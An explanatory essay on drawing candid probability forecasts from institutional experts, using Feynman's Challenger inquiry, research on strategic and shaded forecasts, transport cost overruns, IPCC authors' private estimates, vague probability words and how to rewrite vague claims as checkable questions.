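# Eliciting candid forecasts from experts: blunt questions, specific questions and guarded answers

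## What makes a forecast candid

A forecast is candid when it matches what the speaker believes, even if it turns out to be wrong. Many experts speak for a company, an agency, a central bank or a profession. When asked whether a project will finish late or a machine will fail, they often give a guarded answer, one that is vaguer or safer than what they believe, because a franker answer could bring a bad headline, blame or trouble with an employer. Some give a non-answer, which doesn't supply the information at all. Non-answers include refusals, claims not to know, postponements and changes of subject.

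Interviewers and survey researchers try to get past such replies by rewording the question, protecting the person who answers, rewarding accuracy, or asking again. These methods fix different problems, most of which appear in the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

### The shuttle estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. The commission printed his own findings, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, as Appendix F of its report. The estimates he had heard of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers at NASA, the US space agency, gave the lower ones. He pointed out that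 at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman wanted to know whether engineers and managers disagreed as much about the shuttle's main engines, which had worked, as about the booster rocket that caused the Challenger accident. *An Outsider's Inside View of the Challenger Inquiry* (Feynman, 1988) describes his meeting at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. He had asked to see a couple of engineers without managers, but managers came anyway, with a 123-page presentation. After two hours and 20 pages, he asked outright whether the two groups understood the engines differently. A middle manager named Lovingood said of course not, since he had trained as an engineer himself.

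Feynman then asked each person to write down the probability that a flight would fail because of the engines. Three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote "Cannot quantify" and listed the kinds of studies and checks that go into reliability. Feynman told him he had weaselled, since he had explained how he arrived at his confidence without saying what it was. Lovingood said 100 percent. The engineers were visibly shocked, and he added "minus epsilon", meaning minus a very small quantity. Feynman asked how small. Lovingood answered 1 in 100,000, which is 500 times lower than the engineers' figure, although he had just denied that there was any difference.

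Feynman (1987) had already given the same account, with the same figures, in a Caltech magazine, and he wrote about the inquiry again in his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* His own articles mention no anonymity. The manager was in the room, and Feynman showed him what the engineers had written. Two second-hand versions of the memoir describe the answers as anonymous and give different details. In a summary by the Australian company Fenwick, two booster specialists answer 1 in 200 and 1 in 300. Butterflies and Wheels' *Surely you're joking, NASA* quotes an old Wikipedia entry in which a poll of engineers yields mostly 1 in 50 to 1 in 100. Anyone who relies on these versions will attribute to anonymity a result that Feynman apparently got without it.

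It is still one anecdote, with four respondents and a narrator who was also the questioner. Feynman changed several things at once (paper instead of talk, a number instead of a description, a follow-up when the number didn't come), so the story can't tell us which of them did the work. The split between engineers and managers was also less tidy than the anecdote suggests. For the main engines, Feynman collected these estimates of failure on a mission:

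| Who gave the estimate | Estimate | Failures per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 1,000 to 2,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 | about 333 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

Rocketdyne's engineers gave estimates closer to those of NASA's managers than to those of their fellow engineers at Marshall. Rocketdyne's engineers may have had the manufacturer's interests in mind, or they may have known something about the engines that the others didn't, and we can't tell which from the estimates alone.

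### Four reasons an answer may not report a belief

"Cannot quantify" is a puzzling reply because people in quite different positions could have written it.

Lovingood may never have formed a belief about the number. In a 1985 safety document that Feynman quoted, NASA officials described a difference in philosophy between crewed and uncrewed flight, "numerical probability usage versus engineering judgment". A manager used to relying on engineering judgment might know a great deal about turbine blades without having a probability in mind. If pressed harder, he would make one up on the spot, and the slide from 100 percent to 1 in 100,000 looks a bit like that. An interviewer can help by giving him a way to build an estimate from things he does know, and permission to say "I don't know" if he can't.

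Feynman's estimate for the shuttle engines shows how to build a forecast step by step. In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. Thirteen of the failures fell in the first half of that time and three in the second, so the engineers were evidently fixing things. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds means a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission. A shuttle has three engines, which raises the risk, but it could survive some failures, which lowers it. He concluded that surprises alone gave no grounds for a mission figure below 1 in 500, and the known but unsolved faults added to that risk. An engineer could dispute any of these steps much more easily than the claim that the engines are "very reliable".

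A person may also have a belief and withhold it. While he was checking temperature readings from the launch pad, Feynman telephoned the company that had made the instrument. Its staff became guarded, obviously afraid that they would be blamed for the disaster. He explained that the launch crew had used the instrument too soon after unpacking it, contrary to the manual, and that he only wanted to know how this would affect the readings. Then they told him. A more exact question wouldn't have helped much, because the staff had understood the first one. He had to make answering less risky for them. Anonymity does this for people whose employer might punish them for answering, and so does an interviewer who can credibly explain what the answer is for.

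Shading is harder to spot, because the listener gets what looks like a real answer. The speaker has a belief and reports something a little safer, usually nearer to the official position, meaning the view that the institution has published or expects its staff to give. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. According to Feynman, somebody at Marshall told a Thiokol manager named Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat", and Lund changed his opinion. Perhaps the arguments persuaded him. If they didn't, his new opinion was a shaded one, and nothing in its wording would have given it away. The remedies are to ask for the estimate before the speaker has heard what the institution wants, to compare it with what colleagues say separately, and to make a false number costly later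 by keeping score. (Why institutions push their experts this way is a large subject, and the next section takes it up.)

Finally, the speaker may report the belief faithfully but the listener may misread it. In an episode of Freakonomics, Feynman's daughter Michelle goes through his archives and finds a sheet with the line "Space shuttle operations entail a significant degree of risk". Beside the line is a written question about the magnitude of the risk. An engineer who thinks the risk is 1 in 100 and a manager who thinks it is 1 in 100,000 could both sign the printed sentence. In the 1985 document, NASA officials also wrote that the probability of mission success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. A reader who mistakes a target for a forecast will be misinformed even if nobody meant to mislead.

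People can also misread a forecast when they define the event differently. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some at NASA proposed to count only a blade that had broken through, and by that definition no shuttle engine had ever failed. The remedy is to write resolution criteria, which state exactly what counts as the forecast event happening.

Respondents can also misread a question. When Feynman asked NASA how resilient the booster's rubber seals were in the cold, the request passed down a chain of subordinates, and he got back a stack of paper with the answer to a different question in the middle. It covered how rubber recovers over hours after being squeezed for two hours, but he needed to know how it recovers within fractions of a second.

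Since any of these causes can produce the same reply, it probably makes sense to start with the one that is easiest to check, an unclear question. The asker can restate the question with its terms defined, which takes a minute, without implying an accusation. If the answer is still vague, the asker can find out whether the person has an estimate at all, and only then consider fear or loyalty.

### Bluntness and specificity

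People who want a straight answer often reach for a "direct" question, and that word runs two properties together. A blunt question names the awkward possibility openly. A specific question names the event, the date and the form of the answer, so that somebody can check the answer later. A question can have either property without the other. Here are four that someone might have put to a shuttle manager in 1986:

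- "How is the engine programme going?" (neither blunt nor specific)
- "Are these engines going to kill somebody?" (blunt only)
- "What percentage of flights before the end of 1990 will reach orbit with all three engines running to their planned cut-off?" (specific only)
- "What is the probability, in percent, that an engine failure destroys a shuttle before the end of 1990?" (both)

The manager can answer the second question with "safety is our first priority", and nobody can ever prove that answer wrong. The third question doesn't mention deaths and sounds like routine planning, but answering it commits the manager to a figure.

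Feynman used both kinds at Marshall. He first asked whether managers and engineers saw the engines differently. The question was blunt but quite unspecific, and he got a flat denial. The question on the slips of paper was just as blunt but asked for a probability, and four probabilities side by side are hard to explain away. At a public hearing he asked Lund whether he didn't understand the principles of probability, which was very blunt but didn't ask for a forecast. Feynman wrote that he suddenly had a feeling of the Inquisition.

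Even the slips could have been more specific, because "failure" had no definition. In July 1985 one of Challenger's engines shut down during the climb, and the shuttle reached orbit on the other two. Two engineers could have agreed on how likely each outcome was and still written different numbers if only one of them counted a flight like that as a failure.

### Candour and accuracy

Feynman did not decide whether Lovingood's figure of 1 in 100,000 was a lie. He wrote that NASA's managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they had an almost incredible lack of communication with their own engineers. A passage of the memoir, reprinted in Hackaday's *Books You Should Read Feynman's Appendix to the Challenger Disaster Report* (2017), makes sincere belief more plausible. Managers can discourage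 bad news without forbidding it. If an engineer reports a problem and hears "Well, see what you can do about it" instead of "Tell me more", he soon stops reporting. After a few years of this, the people at the top may honestly think that all is well. Their forecast is then candid but badly wrong, and blunter questions, protection or rewards won't improve it, because the managers don't know about the problems.

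We can check a forecast's accuracy against events, but we can only check its candour indirectly, because nobody else can see what the forecaster believes. One kind of evidence is whether people behave as though they believe their own number. Feynman learned that those who worked on the shuttle's engines kept their fingers crossed on every flight, and that when they saw the shuttle explode, they were all sure the engines were the cause. Their behaviour fits a believed chance of failure of 1 in 200 much better than 1 in 100,000.

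Elicitation is the usual word for a planned procedure that draws out a person's judgement, normally as probabilities or ranges. Feynman's slips of paper were a small, improvised example. Analysts commonly judge the resulting forecasts by their calibration and Brier score.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts, and calibration alone isn't very useful. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, so someone who said "1.5%" before every launch would have been almost perfectly calibrated. But she would have been no help on the morning of Challenger's launch, 28 January 1986. The temperature was 29°F, the coldest previous launch had been at 53°F, and Thiokol's engineers had wanted to stop that flight in particular.

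The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't.

The Brier score can barely distinguish good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. The extreme estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight were the engineers' 1 in 100 and management's 1 in 100,000. Over all 135 flights, the chance of two or more losses is about 39% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under management's. Two shuttles were lost, which almost rules out management's figure. Yet the average Brier scores are 0.0146 for the engineers' figure and 0.0148 for management's, because nearly all of each score comes from the two disasters, and both forecasts gave those a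 low probability.

For the engines, however, the record weakly favours Lovingood's estimate of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' 1 in 200. No engine failure ever destroyed a shuttle. The chance of that record would have been about 51% if the risk per flight had been 1 in 200, and 99.9% if it had been 1 in 100,000. Lovingood's number therefore has the better Brier score, but the evidence favours it by only about two to one. The engineers may have been too pessimistic, or right and lucky, or they may have meant by "failure" something milder than the loss of the shuttle. Later improvements to the engines also make the comparison less clear. None of this shows whether the three engineers wrote down what they believed, but from everything Feynman reported, it seems that they did.

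## Why experts who speak for institutions blur or shade their forecasts

At Thiokol, Lund changed his opinion after his boss told him to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Most pressure on forecasters is less obvious, and some of it doesn't come from a boss. Just wanting people to think she is good at her job gives a forecaster a reason to announce something other than her best guess.

### Looking well informed

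*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) uses a model to explain where this reason comes from. The forecaster in the model knows what everybody already expects and has her own private analysis, which tends to be closer to the truth the more talented she is. Her honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted toward whichever is more reliable.

Suppose everybody expects the economy to grow by 2% next year, but a forecaster's own analysis points to 6%. If the two figures are equally reliable, her honest forecast is 4%. Her clients will judge her talent once the actual growth figure comes out. They know how she combines her information, so if she announces 4%, they can work out that her analysis pointed to 6%, and they will rate her by how close 6% is to the actual figure. But she expects growth of about 4%, so she expects her analysis to look two points too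 high. She would look better if the clients thought it had pointed to 4%, so she announces 3%, which they would take to be the average of 2% and 4%.

This only fools clients who take her at her word. Once they expect her to shade her forecast, they correct for it, which gives her a reason to change her announcement again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that this never settles on a forecast from which clients can recover her exact analysis. She can still be believed, though, if she speaks in broad categories. In their simplest example, the forecaster says "high" whenever her analysis points above 2%, and "low" otherwise. If growth typically differs by about two points from what everybody expects (a standard deviation of 2), clients will correctly take "high" to mean roughly 3.1%. Her forecast is no longer biased, but it leaves out much of what she knew, because clients hear the same word whether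 her analysis pointed to 2.5% or to 6%. An economist who says "somewhat above trend" may well have an exact figure in mind and nothing to gain by stating it.

If clients commit in advance to judging her only by the gap between her announced forecast and the outcome, she does best to announce her honest forecast of 4%. If she knows more about her own talent than her clients do, she can instead have reason to move her forecast away from the common expectation. Talented forecasters' estimates vary more, so a bold forecast can signal talent.

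### Standing out

Forecasters also exaggerate when they compete for a single prize. The *Wall Street Journal* used to reward the most accurate economist in its twice-yearly survey with a write-up. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version of such a contest, there are many rivals, and most of them forecast fairly close to 2% because they all give some weight to the common expectation. If our forecaster moves a little above 4%, she hardly reduces her chance of being exactly right, but she will share the prize with fewer people if she wins. When everybody reasons this way, she announces about 4.5%.

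Forecasters who want publicity may announce different forecasts even if they all believe the same thing, according to Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*. Suppose a hundred forecasters agree that growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%, and that those who turn out to be right share the publicity equally. If all of them announce 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting a hundredth of the publicity. Anyone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters will keep switching until 50 of them announce 2%, 25 announce 1% and 25 announce 3%. Someone reading these forecasts would wrongly think that the forecasters disagreed.

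Laster and colleagues looked for this in 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms gave the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from a newspaper mention, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Economists at industrial corporations, who mostly forecast for internal planning, differed by only 0.37 points. The deviations did not make the forecasts better, and over the whole period the consensus beat 37 of the 38 firms with long enough records. But the type of employer explained only about a tenth of the variation in distance from the consensus, and independents may just have had noisier methods.

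If forecasters exaggerate, their unusually high forecasts will tend to be too high, whereas if they herd, shading towards the common expectation, those forecasts will tend to be too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts found clear evidence of exaggeration rather than herding. Strategy may not be the whole explanation. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* documents that individuals revise their forecasts too strongly, including people who don't call themselves professional forecasters. These people presumably have much less publicity to gain, so ordinary overconfidence may account for some of the pattern.

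### When the client wants a particular number

These models assume that forecasters don't care what anybody does with the forecast, which leaves out a motive that matters a great deal to people who speak for institutions. Consultants who estimate the cost of a proposed railway, for example, care what happens next because a high estimate may stop the project and annoy the client. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, a later review by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), added bias to the list of motives.

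Martin Wachs, a planning scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport proposals. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) reports his findings. Planners, engineers and economists told Wachs again and again that they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors and get projects started. One planner had repeatedly lowered a project's cost forecast and raised its passenger forecast to please a local elected official. Forecasters can do this without tampering with the computer model. As the transport magazine TR News explained, the model will produce a higher passenger forecast if they assume that downtown employment will jump or that car ownership will grow slowly.

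Wachs studied only about ten projects, judging by Flyvbjerg and colleagues' statement that their own sample of 258 was 20 to 30 times the size of his. He also acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. But people rarely invent confessions that make them look bad, and others have volunteered similar ones. In anonymised comments published in TransportXtra's *Input data a key source of error in transport project forecasts* (2013), a planner described clients who respond to realistic numbers by suggesting that he might like to revise them. He and his colleagues had even worked backwards from a "suitable" figure. He added that by the time anyone noticed, the people concerned had moved on.

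To find out whether such stories were typical, Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the final costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion in 20 countries, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of projects and were on average 28% higher (45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, 20% for roads). They argued that honest mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as methods improved, but the underestimates were about as large as they had been 70 years earlier. They doubted that a whole profession could stay innocently optimistic for that long, and concluded that lying was the best explanation.

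Flyvbjerg and colleagues conceded that they had not supplied final proof, and a lopsided record can arise without any lies. Suppose planners honestly estimate 20 projects that will all cost the same, and by chance half the estimates are too high and half are too low. A government that builds the ten cheapest-looking projects will pick the ten with low estimates, and every one will go over budget. They suggested that roads did better because American states get most of their highway money by formula, so road planners have less need to impress anybody. But when projects don't compete, governments are also less likely to favor the underestimated ones, so the road figures fit both explanations.

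Flyvbjerg later emphasised over-optimism instead. In a paper summarised in Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021), he and Bester argue that planners keep underestimating how much geology, schedules and complexity will matter. However, Voulgaris (2017) found that American public transport forecasts became more accurate and less biased as their perceived purpose changed from promoting projects, to competing fairly for money, to informing local decisions. Some of the improvement in cost estimates came from cities choosing more modest projects, but if forecasts get better when their purpose changes, incentives were probably a good part of the problem.

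This dispute matters to anyone who wants a candid forecast from a planner. A planner who has falsified a figure has another one in mind and might reveal it in private. An optimistic planner has already said what he believes, so seeing what similar projects ended up costing would help him more.

### Climate scientists and the fear of crying wolf

The scientists who write for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, don't have a client who profits from low estimates. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that these scientists tend towards low estimates anyway, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than before accepting a mild one. Outsiders reinforce the habit by punishing false alarms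 more harshly than failures to warn.

Brysse and colleagues give an example from February 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of crying wolf for ideological reasons. A NASA spokesman then said that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough.

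Their other main example is the IPCC's 2007 report. New observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was changing much faster than the models had indicated, but the scientists writing the report had no reliable way to calculate how its flow might speed up. They left any future acceleration out of their projection of 0.18 to 0.59 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, and explained the omission in a caveat. Some individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the scientists who wrote the report defended the decision in interviews as the best judgement possible at the time.

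This may not count as shading. RealClimate (2019), a blog written by climate scientists, questioned the whole thesis and suggested that examples like the ice sheets showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. An author who says she can't put a number on something has given an incomplete answer, but she hasn't reported a number she doesn't believe. The record of past projections is also mixed. By Brysse and colleagues' own account, the first IPCC report predicted more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, a reviewer judged that scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

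Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, went further, telling Brysse in 2009 that for many of the IPCC's scenarios, scientists' best guesses were worse than those in the report. If he was right, the IPCC published milder forecasts than its authors believed. But this is one scientist's account, and his own field was ozone.

In 2024 the *Guardian* seemed to supply the missing private opinions. It approached the 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports since 2018 whom it could contact, and 380 replied, according to The Irish Times' *Global temperatures to rise at least 2.5 degrees this century* (2024). It asked how far above pre-industrial levels they thought the global temperature would rise by 2100 (Carrington, 2024). Almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C, and only 6% thought the world would keep to the agreed limit of 1.5°C. Carrington reports that almost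 half of all respondents expected at least 3°C, but Carbon Brief's *World’s top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target* gives this as almost half of the 80%, so the true share could be nearer 40%.

These figures don't show that scientists keep their real views out of the reports, because the reports address a different question. They estimate how much warming will follow if emissions take a given path, and the IPCC declines to say how probable each path is. To answer the *Guardian*, a scientist had to predict what governments, companies and voters will do for the next 75 years. She could agree with every line of the reports and still say 3°C because she doubts that politicians will cut emissions enough.

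An academic survey supports this reading. For *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes, Davis and colleagues put similar questions to IPCC authors and received 211 completed surveys, a response rate of about 23%. The median forecast of peak warming by 2100 was 2.7°C. Modellers project the same figure if countries continue their current policies, so the typical author's personal forecast was already in the published literature. If every country met its pledges, the projection would be 2.1°C. An earlier survey that Wynes and colleagues cite found that 60% of authors in the IPCC's physical science group thought warming of 3°C or more was likely.

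Wynes and colleagues also asked the authors what their peers believed, which roughly tests the least-drama idea. If scientists play down their fears in public, their colleagues should think them more optimistic than they are. The answers on peak warming show no sign of this, since the median was 2.7°C both for the authors' own estimates and for their guesses about their peers. The authors did slightly overestimate their peers' optimism about when the world would reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions, with a median of 2070 for their peers and 2075 for themselves. Wynes and colleagues think this could count as weak evidence for the idea.

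A personal prediction isn't necessarily better thought out than an official one. Two thirds of the authors in this survey expected net zero before 2085, which roughly fits scenarios that keep warming below 2°C, yet 86% expected warming above 2°C. They may have distrusted the scenarios, misread a question or answered quickly. Most people approached for either survey didn't reply, and if worried scientists were more likely to reply, both surveys overstate how much warming IPCC authors expect.

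None of this tests Shanklin's claim. To test it, somebody would have to ask the authors for their best guess of the warming under one of the report's own scenarios.

### When having to justify a forecast helps

Planners, IPCC authors, executives on earnings calls, central bankers whose meeting transcripts are published, and staff at AI companies all know that somebody may ask them to defend what they said. Psychologists call this accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it can improve people's thinking or make it worse, depending mainly on what they know about their audience and when they learn that they will have to explain themselves.

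People who have to justify their views to an audience tend to move towards its view if they know it, which saves them from working out their own. If they don't know it and haven't yet made up their minds, they think harder and look for objections before anyone else can raise them. Once they have committed to a position, having to justify it mostly makes them better at defending it. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they reached their judgement than in whether it turned out well.

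A planner whose client wants a railway knows which forecast will please the client before he starts work. A company's spokesperson has often committed herself to a position in print as well. If an interviewer tells her that she will have to defend her forecast, she will probably prepare a better defence of the official position. It makes more sense for interviewers to reach experts before they have taken a public position, to keep their own opinions out of the question, and to ask how the experts arrived at their forecasts.

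Even then, thinking harder doesn't always produce a better forecast. In some of the experiments, people who expected to justify their judgements gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they were trying to use everything they had been told.

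## Replacing vague words with numbers and checkable events

Asking experts to defend a forecast achieves little if the forecast is too vague to be wrong. Suppose a train company's spokesperson says there is "a real possibility" of a strike next year. She can claim to have been right whether or not the drivers strike, because she only called it a possibility. *How much better can we get*, Tetlock's set of slides on forecasting, gives "a real possibility" a range of 22% to 89% and "it could happen" a range of 2% to 56%.

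### Analysts who agreed on a phrase

People also agree on such phrases without noticing that they mean different things by them. In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the wording, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, so they had all approved the same sentence while disagreeing about whether an attack was more likely than not.

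Kent thought that writers use these phrases, consciously or not, because they seem to have a definite meaning but leave nobody responsible for it. He was equally suspicious of "apparently" and "it seems", since the writer doesn't say to whom it seems. He and a colleague proposed five standard terms. "Probable", for example, would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" would mean 93%, give or take about 6. They had first tried 11 terms but decided that neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions.

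Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language "a bogus precision". They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and won't notice how carefully a writer has chosen "probable". Kent admitted they were right about the readers. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed how people understood the vocabulary of intelligence reports. He found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

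A misread phrase may have contributed to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the American military chiefs privately put the plan's chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". The general who drafted the report had meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

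### How readers interpret probability words

Many organisations now publish a table of terms, roughly as Kent wanted. In NATO's table, "likely" means 60% to 90% and "unlikely" means 10% to 40%. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested whether this works, with 1,202 Canadian and American participants. They saw the table, in some cases without the numbers, and then read a made-up intelligence forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a numerical range or both. Participants could look at the table again before estimating the probability the analyst had in mind.

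Among people who had seen the full table, 40% of those given a word made a best estimate inside the official range, compared with 69% of those given numbers, with or without the word. Pairing the word with the numbers worked no better than giving the numbers alone. Across everyone who got words, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%.

This was an easy test for numbers, because someone who has just read "60%–90%" only has to name a figure in that range. About three in ten people still didn't. The participants came from an online survey panel, and officials who use such tables every day might do better. But the people who looked at the table a second time also understood numbers better than words.

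Experts may avoid numbers because they are clearer than words. Mandel and Irwin mention an old suggestion that people prefer words because words are hard to check afterwards. It is less obvious that words protect a forecaster's reputation. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 people imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely", had "about a 20% chance", was "likely" or had "about a 70% chance". Participants then learned that they had acted on the forecast and whether the stock had gone up or down, and they rated the adviser.

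The adviser who had said "20%" kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely" when the stock rose against the odds, but less when it fell. For the high forecasts, using words or numbers made no difference. Collins and Mandel found the same pattern with another 601 people, using 25% and 75%. They attribute this to the advice people hear in a forecast. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser gets the blame or the credit for it, whereas "a 20% chance" of a large gain could be a reason either to buy or not to buy.

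An interviewer could fairly tell a nervous expert that giving a low number will hurt her less than saying "unlikely" if the event happens. But an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five, so "unlikely" would probably earn her more credit over a career. Collins and Mandel also tested only "likely" and "unlikely", which are fairly definite, and not phrases like "a real possibility", which might protect her better than either.

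### What vague forecasts lose in accuracy

Friedman and colleagues measured how much information is lost when forecasters use broad categories. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers had made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. They sorted the forecasts into two, three or seven categories, replaced each forecast with the middle of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores.

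With three equal categories, for instance, a forecast of 95% becomes 83.3%. If the event happens, the score worsens from 0.0025 to about 0.028. If it doesn't, the rounded forecast does better (0.69 instead of 0.90), so rounding could in principle help people who are too sure of themselves. On average it made the scores worse by these amounts:

| Forecasters | Two categories | Three categories | Seven equal categories | Seven official US intelligence terms |
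|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 15% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in teams | 49% | 18% | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 562% | 236% | 40% | 6.1% |
| Everyone | 31% | 12% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their scores were tiny and a few questions pulled up the average, but even their median loss with two categories was 142%. An untrained forecaster loses almost nothing with seven categories, and it hardly matters whether she says 70% or 73%. Friedman and colleagues found that education and numeracy didn't predict who benefited from finer distinctions once they had allowed for forecasting skill, but that an hour of training in probability did help.

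Their calculation favors words, because it assumes that readers take each term to mean the middle of its range, which Mandel and Irwin's participants often didn't do. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so we can't learn much from the results about forecasts for the next decade. The volunteers also had no employer's position to defend, so although the experiment shows that numbers can preserve what forecasters know, it doesn't show that asking for a number makes a guarded person candid.

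### The clairvoyant test

A number is only useful if both sides know what it refers to. Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, check this with the clairvoyant test, also called the clarity test, which Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) recommends as a way to "make sure we know what we are talking about". A question passes if a clairvoyant who could read every future newspaper and instrument, but had no judgement of her own, could answer it without asking what anybody meant. She could say whether a stock will close above $50 on a given day, but not whether it will do well. Feynman's slips of paper at Marshall would not have passed, because he hadn't said what counted as a failure.

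EFSA, the European Union's food safety authority, has similar rules for questions to scientific experts. Each question must specify the region, period and units, and ask about something observable and preferably familiar to the expert. Researchers who skip this step can end up with answers they can't interpret. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes a survey about two industrial chemicals in which the experts turned out to have different ideas of what counted as a "policy action". They also complained that the form had no box for "I don't know".

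### Rewriting a corporate sentence

Suppose the train company's spokesperson says, "We expect significant disruption in the coming years." An interviewer can turn this into a specific question in five steps.

1. Choose an event. "Disruption" could mean strikes, late trains, engineering works or lost revenue, so the interviewer asks which of these she has in mind. She says cancelled trains.
2. Set a threshold for "significant". If the company cancelled 3% of its trains last year, it will almost certainly cancel some in future and almost certainly won't cancel half. A threshold of 5% would be clearly worse than last year, and she may be genuinely unsure whether the company will reach it.
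3. Set a date. "The coming years" never run out, so nobody can ever say that the forecast failed. The interviewer picks the calendar year 2028.
4. Name a source that will settle the matter, such as the rail regulator's annual statistics. The resolution criteria should say whether a train that stops halfway counts as cancelled, whether later corrections to the figures matter, and what happens if the regulator stops publishing them.
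5. Ask for a probability.

The question is now: "What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that your company will cancel at least 5% of its planned trains in 2028, according to the first annual figures from the regulator?" The clairvoyant only has to look up one number. The spokesperson could have said the original sentence whether she believed the probability was 10% or 70%. Now she has to choose a number or openly refuse to answer. The 5% threshold may influence her choice, as answer formats often do.

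### Asking for a range

The interviewer could avoid suggesting a threshold by asking what share of trains the company will cancel in 2028. A single best guess would not show how unsure the spokesperson is, but people who give a range usually make it too narrow. Ranges they are 90% sure of often contain the true value only about half the time.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tried a procedure with four questions. In the train example, they would be:

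1. Realistically, what is the lowest share of trains the company could cancel?
2. Realistically, what is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true figure will fall between your lowest and highest?

The usual procedure has only three questions because the interviewer sets the confidence level for the range in advance, at 80% for example. Here the expert chooses a range and then says how confident she is that it contains the true value.

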